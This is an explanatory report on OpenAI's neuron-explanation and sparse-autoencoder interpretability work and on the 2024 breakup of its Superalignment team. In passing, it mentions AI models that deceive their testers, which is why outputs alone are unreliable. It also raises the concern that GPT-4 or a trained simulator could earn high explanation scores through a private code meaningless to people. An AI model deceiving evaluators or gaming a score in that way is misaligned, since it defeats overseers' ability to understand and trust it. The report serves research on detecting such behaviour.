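# OpenAI's sparse-autoencoder and automated interpretability research before and after the 2024 safety departures

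## What interpretability researchers look for inside a language model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar systems. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than writing the program's rules by hand, so nobody knows exactly how the finished program works. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has published research on this problem since 2017. It released its two large projects on language models in May 2023 and June 2024, and the leaders of its main long-term safety team left just before the second came out. This report examines whether OpenAI continued the same line of work afterwards, and at a similar scale.

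The main events are these:

- **May 2023:** OpenAI publishes a method in which its model GPT-4 writes explanations of the neurons of an older model, GPT-2.
- **July 2023:** OpenAI sets up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.
- **May 2024:** Sutskever and Leike leave, and news outlets report that OpenAI has dissolved the team.
- **6 June 2024:** OpenAI publishes a sparse autoencoder that splits the activity inside GPT-4 into 16 million candidate concepts.
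- **2025:** OpenAI researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the causes of misaligned behaviour.
- **November 2025:** OpenAI publishes small language models with very few internal connections, which makes them easier to trace.
- **2026:** OpenAI comes to an arrangement with Goodfire, an outside interpretability company.

### Why outputs are not enough

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. They mostly test a model by giving it inputs and judging its outputs. This fails when testing for deception, because a deceptive model's answers are unreliable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding its rival Anthropic, compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 project, also warns that outputs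 may not reveal whether a model relies on biased shortcuts or deceives its users.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can read it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that this is currently more useful than anything that has come from taking networks apart, but calls full reliance on written reasoning "brittle" because the reasoning may stop being informative. Reverse-engineering the computation itself, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability, requires fewer assumptions but is much slower. Detecting deception was one reason for starting the research, but in 2023 OpenAI conceded that its techniques still had a long way to go before they could reveal dishonesty.

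### Tokens, neurons and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and outputs a score for every token that might come next. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of this design that most interpretability work now uses. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, from 2020). Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. This running list is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into the scores for the next token.

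Every layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from one token's list to another's. The other part, the MLP, works on each token separately and contains the neurons.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the text so far is the single token "Barack" and the residual stream has only three numbers, starting at 2, 0, 1. A neuron multiplies these by its weights, say 1, 0 and 1, adds the results and subtracts a threshold of 1. Its activation on this token is therefore 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2. The neuron then multiplies its output pattern, say 0, 1.5, 0, by this activation and adds the result to the stream, which becomes 2, 3, 1. If the score for the token "Obama" rises mainly with the middle number, "Obama" is now a more likely continuation. If the token is "banana" instead, and the stream starts at −1, 0, 1, the total is −1. The neuron turns negative totals into zero, so the stream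 doesn't change.

In a real model, a researcher sees only the numbers. Researchers usually start by running a lot of text through the model, collecting the passages on which a given neuron's activation is high, and looking for what those passages share. In the example, the common element would be easy to find because all the passages would contain "Barack".

Researchers have more reason to begin with neurons than with the individual dimensions of the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no special reason to expect any single dimension to mean something. Neurons are different because the cut-off at zero applies to each one separately. The stream is also very crowded. In real models it has from hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, but a single layer typically has four times as many neurons.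 Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

### Neurons with one meaning and neurons with several

OpenAI's first readable neuron surprised the researchers who found it. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a network of an older design, with 4,096 units, that learned to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. When the researchers used those units to sort reviews into positive and negative, one unit carried almost all of the signal. They then had the network write its own reviews and found that they could control the sentiment of the text by overwriting that unit's value, which is better evidence of the unit's role than a correlation.

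A larger programme followed under Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 to 2020, according to *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The team, called Clarity, studied models that process images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves or to dogs' heads, and traced the connections that build them. A car neuron, for instance, draws on neurons for windows at the top of the picture and wheels at the bottom. The paper called such a group of units and connections a circuit. The team also found neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures and text, that respond to Spider-Man as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. In 2020 Olah left OpenAI with Amodei and others, and the group founded Anthropic, where they applied the same approach to language models. Nick Cammarata and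 Gabriel Goh, who had both worked on *Zoom In*, stayed at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2023 neuron paper (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), whose statement of contributions credits Cammarata with the initial idea.

The Clarity team had also run into polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite it as much as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which showed that it wasn't detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to analyze. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations that can't be considered separately.

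Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. Amodei recalls that a few made sense immediately, but the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts. In one small language model, Anthropic researchers found a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something a person could name. It can be thought of as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, though it may coincide with a single neuron. Olah's team had proposed superposition because of what they saw in the layer after the car neuron. That layer had no clean car neuron, and the car signal seemed to spread over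 neurons that mostly respond to dogs. A later layer could still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. The network in the paper compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx*, then approximates the original as ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*). The matrix *W* contains one vector for each feature, *b* is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

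Take three equally important features and only two dimensions. The best arrangement, if the features are rarely active, is an equilateral triangle: three arrows of length 1 pointing away from the centre, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To store the active features, add up their arrows. To read a feature back, multiply the stored point by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and sum. With the offset at zero, this happens:

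| Active features | Stored point | Read back | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly, because its interference with the other two is negative and ReLU sets negative values to zero. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

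Whether it helps to fit three features into two dimensions as a triangle depends on how often the features are active together. If each feature is either on or off, independently of the others, and is on 5% of the time, the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004 per input, compared with 0.05 for giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third. If each is on half the time, the triangle's error is about 0.56 and the error from dropping a feature is 0.50, so dropping one is better. The trained networks followed the same pattern. When features were nearly always active, the networks kept only the most important ones, and as features became rarer, they packed in more. Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets by dividing the squared length of its arrow by the total squared overlap of all the arrows, including its own, with its direction.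 For the triangle, that is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds of a dimension per feature.

If the two dimensions are two neurons, the first neuron's activation is 1 when the first feature is active and −0.5 when either of the others is. Because it responds to all three features, someone who studied that neuron alone would find its behavior confusing. Each feature has a consistent direction, but these directions do not match the neurons one to one.

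Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks, and the doubt later grew. In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, disowned the car-and-dog example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, writing that nothing later in the network recovers the car signal from the dog neurons. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit like it. Cammarata puts the share of interpretable neurons in the 2023 OpenAI project at about 1.7% on the most generous measure, but estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the newer open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on the choice of threshold.

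Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron they studied is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the Gospel writer John. Judged by its inputs, it looks polysemantic, meaning that it represents unrelated concepts, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do.

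In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost intact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, which is far too many for a person to read even if each neuron is understandable. The results do weaken the case that neurons can't be usefully interpreted, though they come from newer models and better tools than anyone had in 2023.

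### The two ideas OpenAI pursued

OpenAI's researchers in 2023 and 2024 took tangled neurons as a fact of life, and they tried two ways of dealing with them.

One approach was to keep studying individual neurons but automate their interpretation. People had inspected neurons by hand, which is impractical for a network with tens or hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. OpenAI's 2023 project had GPT-4 describe what each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons responds to, then scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's real activations. But a short description of a neuron with several meanings, such as the cat-and-car neuron, will leave some of them out or turn into a list. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation and the possibility that a neuron stands for a single concept that people have no word for.

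The other idea was to find cleaner units first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations using only a few units at a time from a very large set. The triangle shows why this might work. If features are rare, nearly every stored point lies on one of three lines running out from the centre. An autoencoder with three units, limited to using one per point, does best when each unit lines up with one of those lines. It then recovers the three features that the two neurons had mixed. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same reasoning for real models: activations are dense, with every neuron firing on every input, while only a small fraction of all concepts matters in any one context.

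Nobody knows in advance how many features GPT-4 has, or whether each one corresponds to a single direction in the model's activations. The autoencoder's units are therefore only candidate features, and someone still has to work out what each one means. Sixteen million units are too many to interpret by hand, so this step also needs automatic explanation. Amodei describes Anthropic using an AI system to label the features that its sparse autoencoders had found.

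## Using GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons, 2023 to early 2024

OpenAI published its attempt to automate interpreting neurons on 9 May 2023. It covered every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. OpenAI described the project as part of a larger plan to automate alignment research. The method was appealing because more capable models should write better explanations.

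### Explain, simulate, score

To find text that activates each neuron, the researchers ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL, recorded every neuron's activation on every token, and picked the five excerpts on which the neuron's activation peaked highest. Those figures come from *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of notes for a university class, gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20 instead. GPT-4 received the excerpts as a list, with one token per line and its activation beside it on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. In one of the better results, shown in National Taiwan University's lecture slides *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to Explain AI"), GPT-4 described a neuron as responding to "words and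 phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly".

Many wrong descriptions would sound just as plausible, so the next step tests whether the description can predict the neuron's activations. A separate run of GPT-4, called the simulator, gets the explanation and text that the explainer was not given, but not the real activations. For each token, it predicts how strongly a neuron that fits the explanation would fire, from 0 to 10. The prediction is the average of all the numbers from 0 to 10, each weighted by the probability that GPT-4 gave it. If GPT-4 gives 6 and 8 a probability of one half each, the prediction is 7.

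The explanation score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the predicted activations *s*:

score = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √( Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² )

Here *i* runs over the tokens, and *ā* and *s̄* are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and a score of 0 means they don't track them.

In an example with invented numbers, the simulator predicts how the neuron for doing things properly will respond to the five tokens "She did the job properly". It predicts a strong response to "properly" and a mild one to "did", which describes an action. The real neuron does not respond to "did" but responds a little to "job". The predicted and actual responses both average 2.

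| Token | Real | Predicted | Real − 2 | Predicted − 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| did | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| the | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| job | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| properly | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 30 |

The products add up to 36. The squared differences add up to 48 for the real activations and 38 for the predicted ones, so the score is 36 / √(48 × 38), or about 0.84. If GPT-4 had written "verbs in the past tense" and the simulator had predicted 10 for "did" and 0 for everything else, the score would be about −0.32. Correlation ignores scale, so halving every prediction in the table would leave the score at 0.84. A high score therefore requires predicting where the neuron fires more and where it fires less, but not how strongly it fires overall.

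The simulator processed ten excerpts per neuron, five containing top activations and five chosen at random, for a total of about 640 tokens. Neurons fire rarely, so random text alone would often show almost no activity, but including some lowers the scores of explanations that are too broad. The mixture can still overrate explanations of polysemantic neurons. If a neuron's strongest activations all belong to one of its meanings, an explanation can miss the others and still score well.

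The researchers also devised a stricter score based on ablation. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They then did the same with the neuron's average activation, a constant that carries no information about the text. As Atkinson and Feucht set it out:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

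Both changes are measured as Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over tokens. If the predictions shift the output by 0.004 and the average shifts it by 0.010, the score is 0.6. A perfect simulation would leave the output unchanged and score 1. This score is more informative than correlation because it weights errors by how much they affect the rest of the model, but it takes a lot of compute. The researchers found that correlation was a reasonable substitute and mostly used that.

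Because GPT-4 both writes and reads the explanations, it could in principle score well by using a private code that means nothing to people. When the researchers asked people to compare explanations, however, they preferred the higher-scoring ones. Conversely, a weak simulator can give an accurate explanation a low score, according to slides from National Taiwan University.

### Most explanations scored badly

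*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which later extended the method, gives the average score of GPT-4's explanations as 0.151. Explanations by human contractors averaged only 0.18, according to the Taiwanese slides. GPT-4 did worse than people, as OpenAI reported, but the gap was small and both scored low. This suggests that GPT-4's writing was not the main problem. Either the neurons have no short description, or the simulator can't use one.

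OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and outside researchers later counted about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI called most of the neurons it found "not very interesting". Scores fell with depth, and according to Lee and colleagues, the thousand best-explained neurons were mostly in early layers. OpenAI also built a lookup table to see how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on single tokens. The table predicts a neuron's activation on a token from its average activation on that token elsewhere. OpenAI's statement of contributions credits Dan Mossing with finding neurons for similes and other less trivial patterns by comparing explanations with these token-only predictions.

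In its failed explanations, GPT-4 tended to look for something the active tokens had in common and miss what came before them. It described one neuron as responding to "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", which scored 0.14. A person who looked at the same neuron saw that it fires after a spelling mistake. GPT-4 described another neuron as responding to numbers, ordinal terms and possessives, but it fires where a pattern breaks off.

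Some changes raised the scores. The researchers asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its own explanation, ran them through GPT-2 XL and had GPT-4 use the activations to revise the explanation. An example in the slides shows why this can help. The explanation for one neuron was the word "all" when it was based only on sentences that made the neuron fire strongly, but it became "not all" after sentences on which the neuron did not fire strongly were included. Training models with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its activation, also made neurons easier to explain. Larger explainers did better, but the gains came slowly. Larger simulators also did better but did not reach human quality.

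The size of the model being explained mattered more. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet" as it grows, which OpenAI thought might be because later layers are harder to explain. This was perhaps the most discouraging result for a method meant to keep pace with AI, since the explainer and the model it explains grow together.

Leo Gao tried changing the unit being explained instead of the explanation. His procedure starts with a random direction, a mixture of neurons, and has GPT-4 explain and simulate it in the usual way. It then holds the predictions fixed, adjusts the direction so that its real activations match them better, and repeats the process with a new explanation. In layer 10, where the neurons had an average score of 0.147, the directions found this way averaged 0.718, better than about 98.5% of the neurons. Although the procedure may reward a direction for fitting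 a description whether or not GPT-2 XL uses that direction, the high scores suggest that the explainer was not the cause of the neurons' low scores. Gao was later the first author of the 2024 sparse-autoencoder paper, whose method searches for better units without using an explainer.

Better prompting improved the explanations written by the weaker GPT-3.5 but made little difference with GPT-4. Lee and colleagues suspected that a column of tokens and numbers is hard to read, so they tried showing the plain excerpt followed by a list of the most active tokens. This cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the researchers also rated the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them, and the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the two prompts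 had nearly equal scores (0.121 and 0.124) and ratings (4.37 and 4.40).

OpenAI listed several limits of its method besides the trouble with polysemantic neurons. The explanations describe what makes a neuron fire but not what effect its firing has. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the explanation would be the same. Because the explanations describe correlations without the mechanisms behind them, even a high-scoring one could fail on unusual text. The procedure also needed a lot of computing power.

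### Checking the highest-scoring explanations

OpenAI counted neurons that scored 0.8 or more as well explained. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, published four months after the release, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took a random 300 of these neurons and treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and nothing else.

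To test the "everything" half, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To test the "nothing else" half, they searched a large body of text for tokens that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the examples that its explanation covered (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the examples on which the neuron fired (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons.

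Some explanations did not fully match when their neurons fired. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for four-digit years fired on 1959 in one sentence but not on 2003 in another. A colour neuron responded to violet and pink but not to magenta.

Huang and colleagues describe how such explanations can still get high scores. A neuron might fire only on "2000", while its explanation reads "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score comes from five excerpts with top activations, all of which contain "2000", and five random excerpts. If 0.1% of all text excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵, or about 0.5%. Otherwise, the mistake goes undetected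 and the explanation can get a perfect score.

The test is harsher than necessary in some ways. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI's score mostly reflects strong activations, and weak ones are often the messiest. This probably lowers recall, but it doesn't explain why one neuron fails to activate on "Thursday". They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a neuron's F1 score and its explanation score. But every neuron in the sample had an explanation score of at least 0.8, and such a narrow range hides most relationships. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether a neuron scoring 0.8 has a better explanation than one scoring 0.1.

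In their other experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons to process the concepts in their explanations. The model can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, copying in the activation it has when the sentence mentions 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together account for about 27% of all the explanations. On each task they swapped the activations of whole groups of neurons, because a concept may well be spread over many. They chose the groups by explanation score, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words.

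Groups of neurons chosen by explanation score did about as well as random groups, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Groups chosen by their activations did far better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. So the activations contained the information, but the explanations left out much of it. Huang and colleagues never found a single neuron that changed the answer when swapped.

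"Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons" attributes part of the problem with OpenAI's explanations to their being written in English. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear exactly what "pizza and related food items" includes. Others commonly give a general category followed by "specifically" and a narrower one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. The paper suggests that something closer to a programming language might work better.

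A high explanation score is therefore decent evidence of what a neuron's strongest activations on ordinary text have in common, but it is not enough for editing a model or certifying that it lacks some tendency. The explanations work better as hypotheses, and Huang and colleagues said they could be useful for exploration.

### Transformer Debugger

OpenAI's next release came on 12 March 2024, when the Superalignment team published a tool for working out why a small language model gives a particular answer. *Transformer Debugger*, the announcement, describes the tool as combining automatic explanations with sparse autoencoders.

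A user starts with a prompt and a question, such as why the model produces one token rather than another, or why an attention head attends to a certain word. The tool identifies the neurons, attention heads and autoencoder latents that contribute to the behaviour and shows an automatically generated explanation for each. The user can then intervene while the model is running and see how the behaviour changes, without writing any code. These interventions can help the user notice a misleading explanation. They also partly show what a neuron does after it fires, which the 2023 explanations left out.

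InfoQ (2024) reported that the release included software for running GPT-2 models and their autoencoders, along with collections of the text that most strongly activates each neuron, attention head and latent. OpenAI was therefore sharing sparse autoencoders for small models three months before it published the one for GPT-4.

William Saunders, who devised the simulation and scoring steps in 2023, briefly describes the work in *William S's Shortform*. He recalls turning Cammarata's idea into a working method and then managing a team of four that studied features in context, which led to the debugger. He resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024, about a month before the debugger came out.

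### EleutherAI and Transluce take up the method

Sparse autoencoders produced millions of units, called latents, and explaining them all could have cost millions of dollars. To reduce the cost, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI published an open pipeline for explaining latents, along with five new methods for scoring the explanations that were cheaper to run than the earlier state of the art (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*).

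The savings were large. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. That is a fall from about 13 cents per latent to less than a tenth of a cent. At the same rates, the 16 million latents of OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder would cost about $14,000 to explain instead of some $2.1 million. (The rates would not carry over exactly, but the difference between a rounding error and a serious budget item would.)

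One of the new scores, intervention scoring, rates an explanation by how the model's output changes when a researcher changes the latent. Paulo and colleagues found that it can account for latents that existing methods leave unexplained. This may be because some latents have a clear effect on the output but no obvious pattern in what activates them. Paulo and colleagues also recommend writing explanations that hold across a wider range of activating text, not only the text that activates the latent most strongly. Both changes address criticisms that Huang and colleagues had made of the 2023 scores.

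Transluce, an independent research lab, kept working on neurons. In October 2024 Choi and colleagues released explanations for all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model several times the size of GPT-2 XL. Each neuron got one explanation for its positive values and another for its negative values. One neuron, for example, responds to the American West Coast at one extreme and to places further east at the other.

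Choi and colleagues' main improvement was to generate many explanations for each neuron and keep the best. They show five attempts for one neuron. Four, involving technical terms, capital letters, official documents or reliability, score between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, that the neuron responds to fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scores 0.86. A single attempt would probably have missed this pattern, and the neuron would have seemed unreadable. They then trained one small model on the best explanations so that it would write good ones more often, and another to act as the simulator. They took the best of 25 attempts for each neuron, at a total cost of about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

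The researchers compared the automatic explanations with those written by a human expert, one of their own team, for 100 neurons. The automatic explanations scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. The expert could see the simulator's scores and revise, but wrote only about three explanations per neuron, compared with 25 automatic ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence that making many attempts helps than that the automatic method understands neurons better.

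Transluce's 0.61 and OpenAI's 0.151 aren't comparable, because they come from different models, simulators and mixes of text. Transluce used 20 top excerpts to 5 random ones, while OpenAI used equal numbers. The simulator alone makes a large difference. When Choi and colleagues scored the same explanations with an untrained simulator prompted in OpenAI's original way, the automatic ones dropped to 0.38 and the expert's to 0.34. They warn that a trained simulator may learn links between wording and activations that mean nothing to a person, a new form of the 2023 worry about a private code. With either simulator, the automatic explanations scored higher than the expert's, a gain over the human baseline that OpenAI never achieved.

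Some of the old problems remained. Users of Transluce's tools found "bible" neurons that fire on text with nothing biblical in it. Choi and colleagues noted that steering also requires knowing in which related contexts a neuron does *not* fire, and they wanted a score that measures this.

### Structured explanations and agents, 2025 and 2026

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addressed Huang and colleagues' complaint about vague English by replacing free text with a structured language for describing features. The language is named after the patterns that programmers use to search text. The structured descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones on the paper's benchmarks, and shorter and more consistent. In user studies, they also helped people form a correct picture of a feature. Their fixed structure makes it possible to measure how complicated each description is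 and compare layers, which is hard to do with sentences. Since accuracy did not rise, vagueness may have been less of a problem for the scores than for the people using the explanations.

Other researchers replaced the single explanation per neuron with a separate description for each of its meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides this work among several AI agents. One writes broad guesses about a neuron from the examples that activate it most. Others break the guesses into simple parts and group these into separate meanings. A last agent revises the description of each meaning by checking it against the neuron's activations. For a neuron like InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, this would produce two or three precise descriptions.

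In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it would like models to form, test and revise hypotheses the way an interpretability researcher does. The most complete version of this so far is in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026). Its agent proposes competing explanations of a feature, writes and runs prompts designed to tell them apart, and revises the explanations. A second loop looks for features worth explaining by generating sets of prompts, grouping them by the similarity of the model's activations, and picking out features that separate the groups. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested the system on Google's Gemma 2 models and on neurons in weight-sparse transformers, models with few connections that OpenAI introduced in November 2025. The system improved on explanations written in one go and found features specific to particular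 languages and to safety.

There is no agreed best result because each group uses its own models and scores. Transluce's experience shows how much changing the simulator alone can affect the scores. The newer systems all test an explanation on text chosen to show where it fails. The 2023 score included no such test, and revising explanations with counterexamples was an additional step.

### Whether OpenAI published a successor

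OpenAI doesn't appear to have repeated the 2023 project on a larger or newer model. It later used a somewhat different method to add explanations for GPT-2 Small, a smaller model than the original, to the public collection, according to SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability*, an automatic summary of the repository. Transformer Debugger used the explanations but wasn't meant to improve them, and the June 2024 paper used automatic explanation mainly as one way to grade its latents. Although OpenAI had introduced a score for checking explanations more than a year earlier, its summary of that paper said "we don't have good ways to check the validity of interpretations".

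The method has stayed in use longer outside OpenAI than inside it. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of language models, still offers OpenAI's original prompt as one of its explanation types. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* shows GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo using the prompt on other companies' models, with changes Johnny Lin made so that it would work with newer explainers. Bills and Saunders gave feedback on Transluce's draft. Gao, Henk Tillman, Gabriel Goh and Jeff Wu, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, went on to work on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI.

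## The departures of spring 2024 and the paper that followed

OpenAI's sparse-autoencoder researchers worked in the Superalignment team, which the company announced on 5 July 2023, two months after it published the neuron explanations. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

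Leike and Sutskever planned to build an AI system about as good at research as a person, then use it to do alignment research on a large scale. To check that this system was itself safe, they proposed automating the search for bad behaviour and the search for problems in the model's internal workings. They called the second automated interpretability. The neuron project had been an early attempt at it, though its scores were far too low for this purpose.

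OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, which it would spend over four years.

### Resignations and the end of the team

In November 2023 Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within days. Sutskever then stopped working from the San Francisco office, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024). According to some reports, he still led the team remotely. But people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that he had no part in directing it after Thanksgiving. If they are right, Leike led the team without him for its last six months.

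Several researchers left before the two leaders did. William Saunders, who had worked on the neuron explanations, resigned in February 2024, and the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo quit in April. Cullen O'Keefe also resigned. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly for leaking information, and Pavel Izmailov, whom it had already moved off the Superalignment team. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* reported these five departures and those of Sutskever and Leike, all since November.

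Sutskever announced his exit on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and Leike followed within hours with a two-word post, "I resigned." Their explanations differed. As Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, reported, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI and that he was leaving for a project of personal importance. Leike waited until Friday 17 May, then wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for a long time and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". (Kahn dates Leike's resignation to that Friday, but Hetzner had already reported it on the Wednesday.)

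News of the dissolution came out the same Friday. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group across its research instead of keeping it as a separate unit. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) adds that, according to the company, this change had begun "weeks ago", and a report carried by Nordot gives the same timing. According to Kahn, OpenAI did not tell the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team until after Leike had resigned. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI started moving people before it told everyone. But Kahn's account suggests that the resignations led to the reorganization, while OpenAI's suggests that it was already under way.

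### Who took over, and where the researchers went

John Schulman, another co-founder, became scientific lead for alignment, and Jakub Pachocki replaced Sutskever as chief scientist. Schulman had also left by late August, according to Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*. The Next Web describes a later group, Mission Alignment, as Superalignment's successor. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026, after 16 months.

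According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, other research groups had reportedly absorbed the rest of the staff. Kokotajlo, who still had friends at the company, told Goldman that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. The press reports don't identify the teams that took in the interpretability researchers, or who set their priorities.

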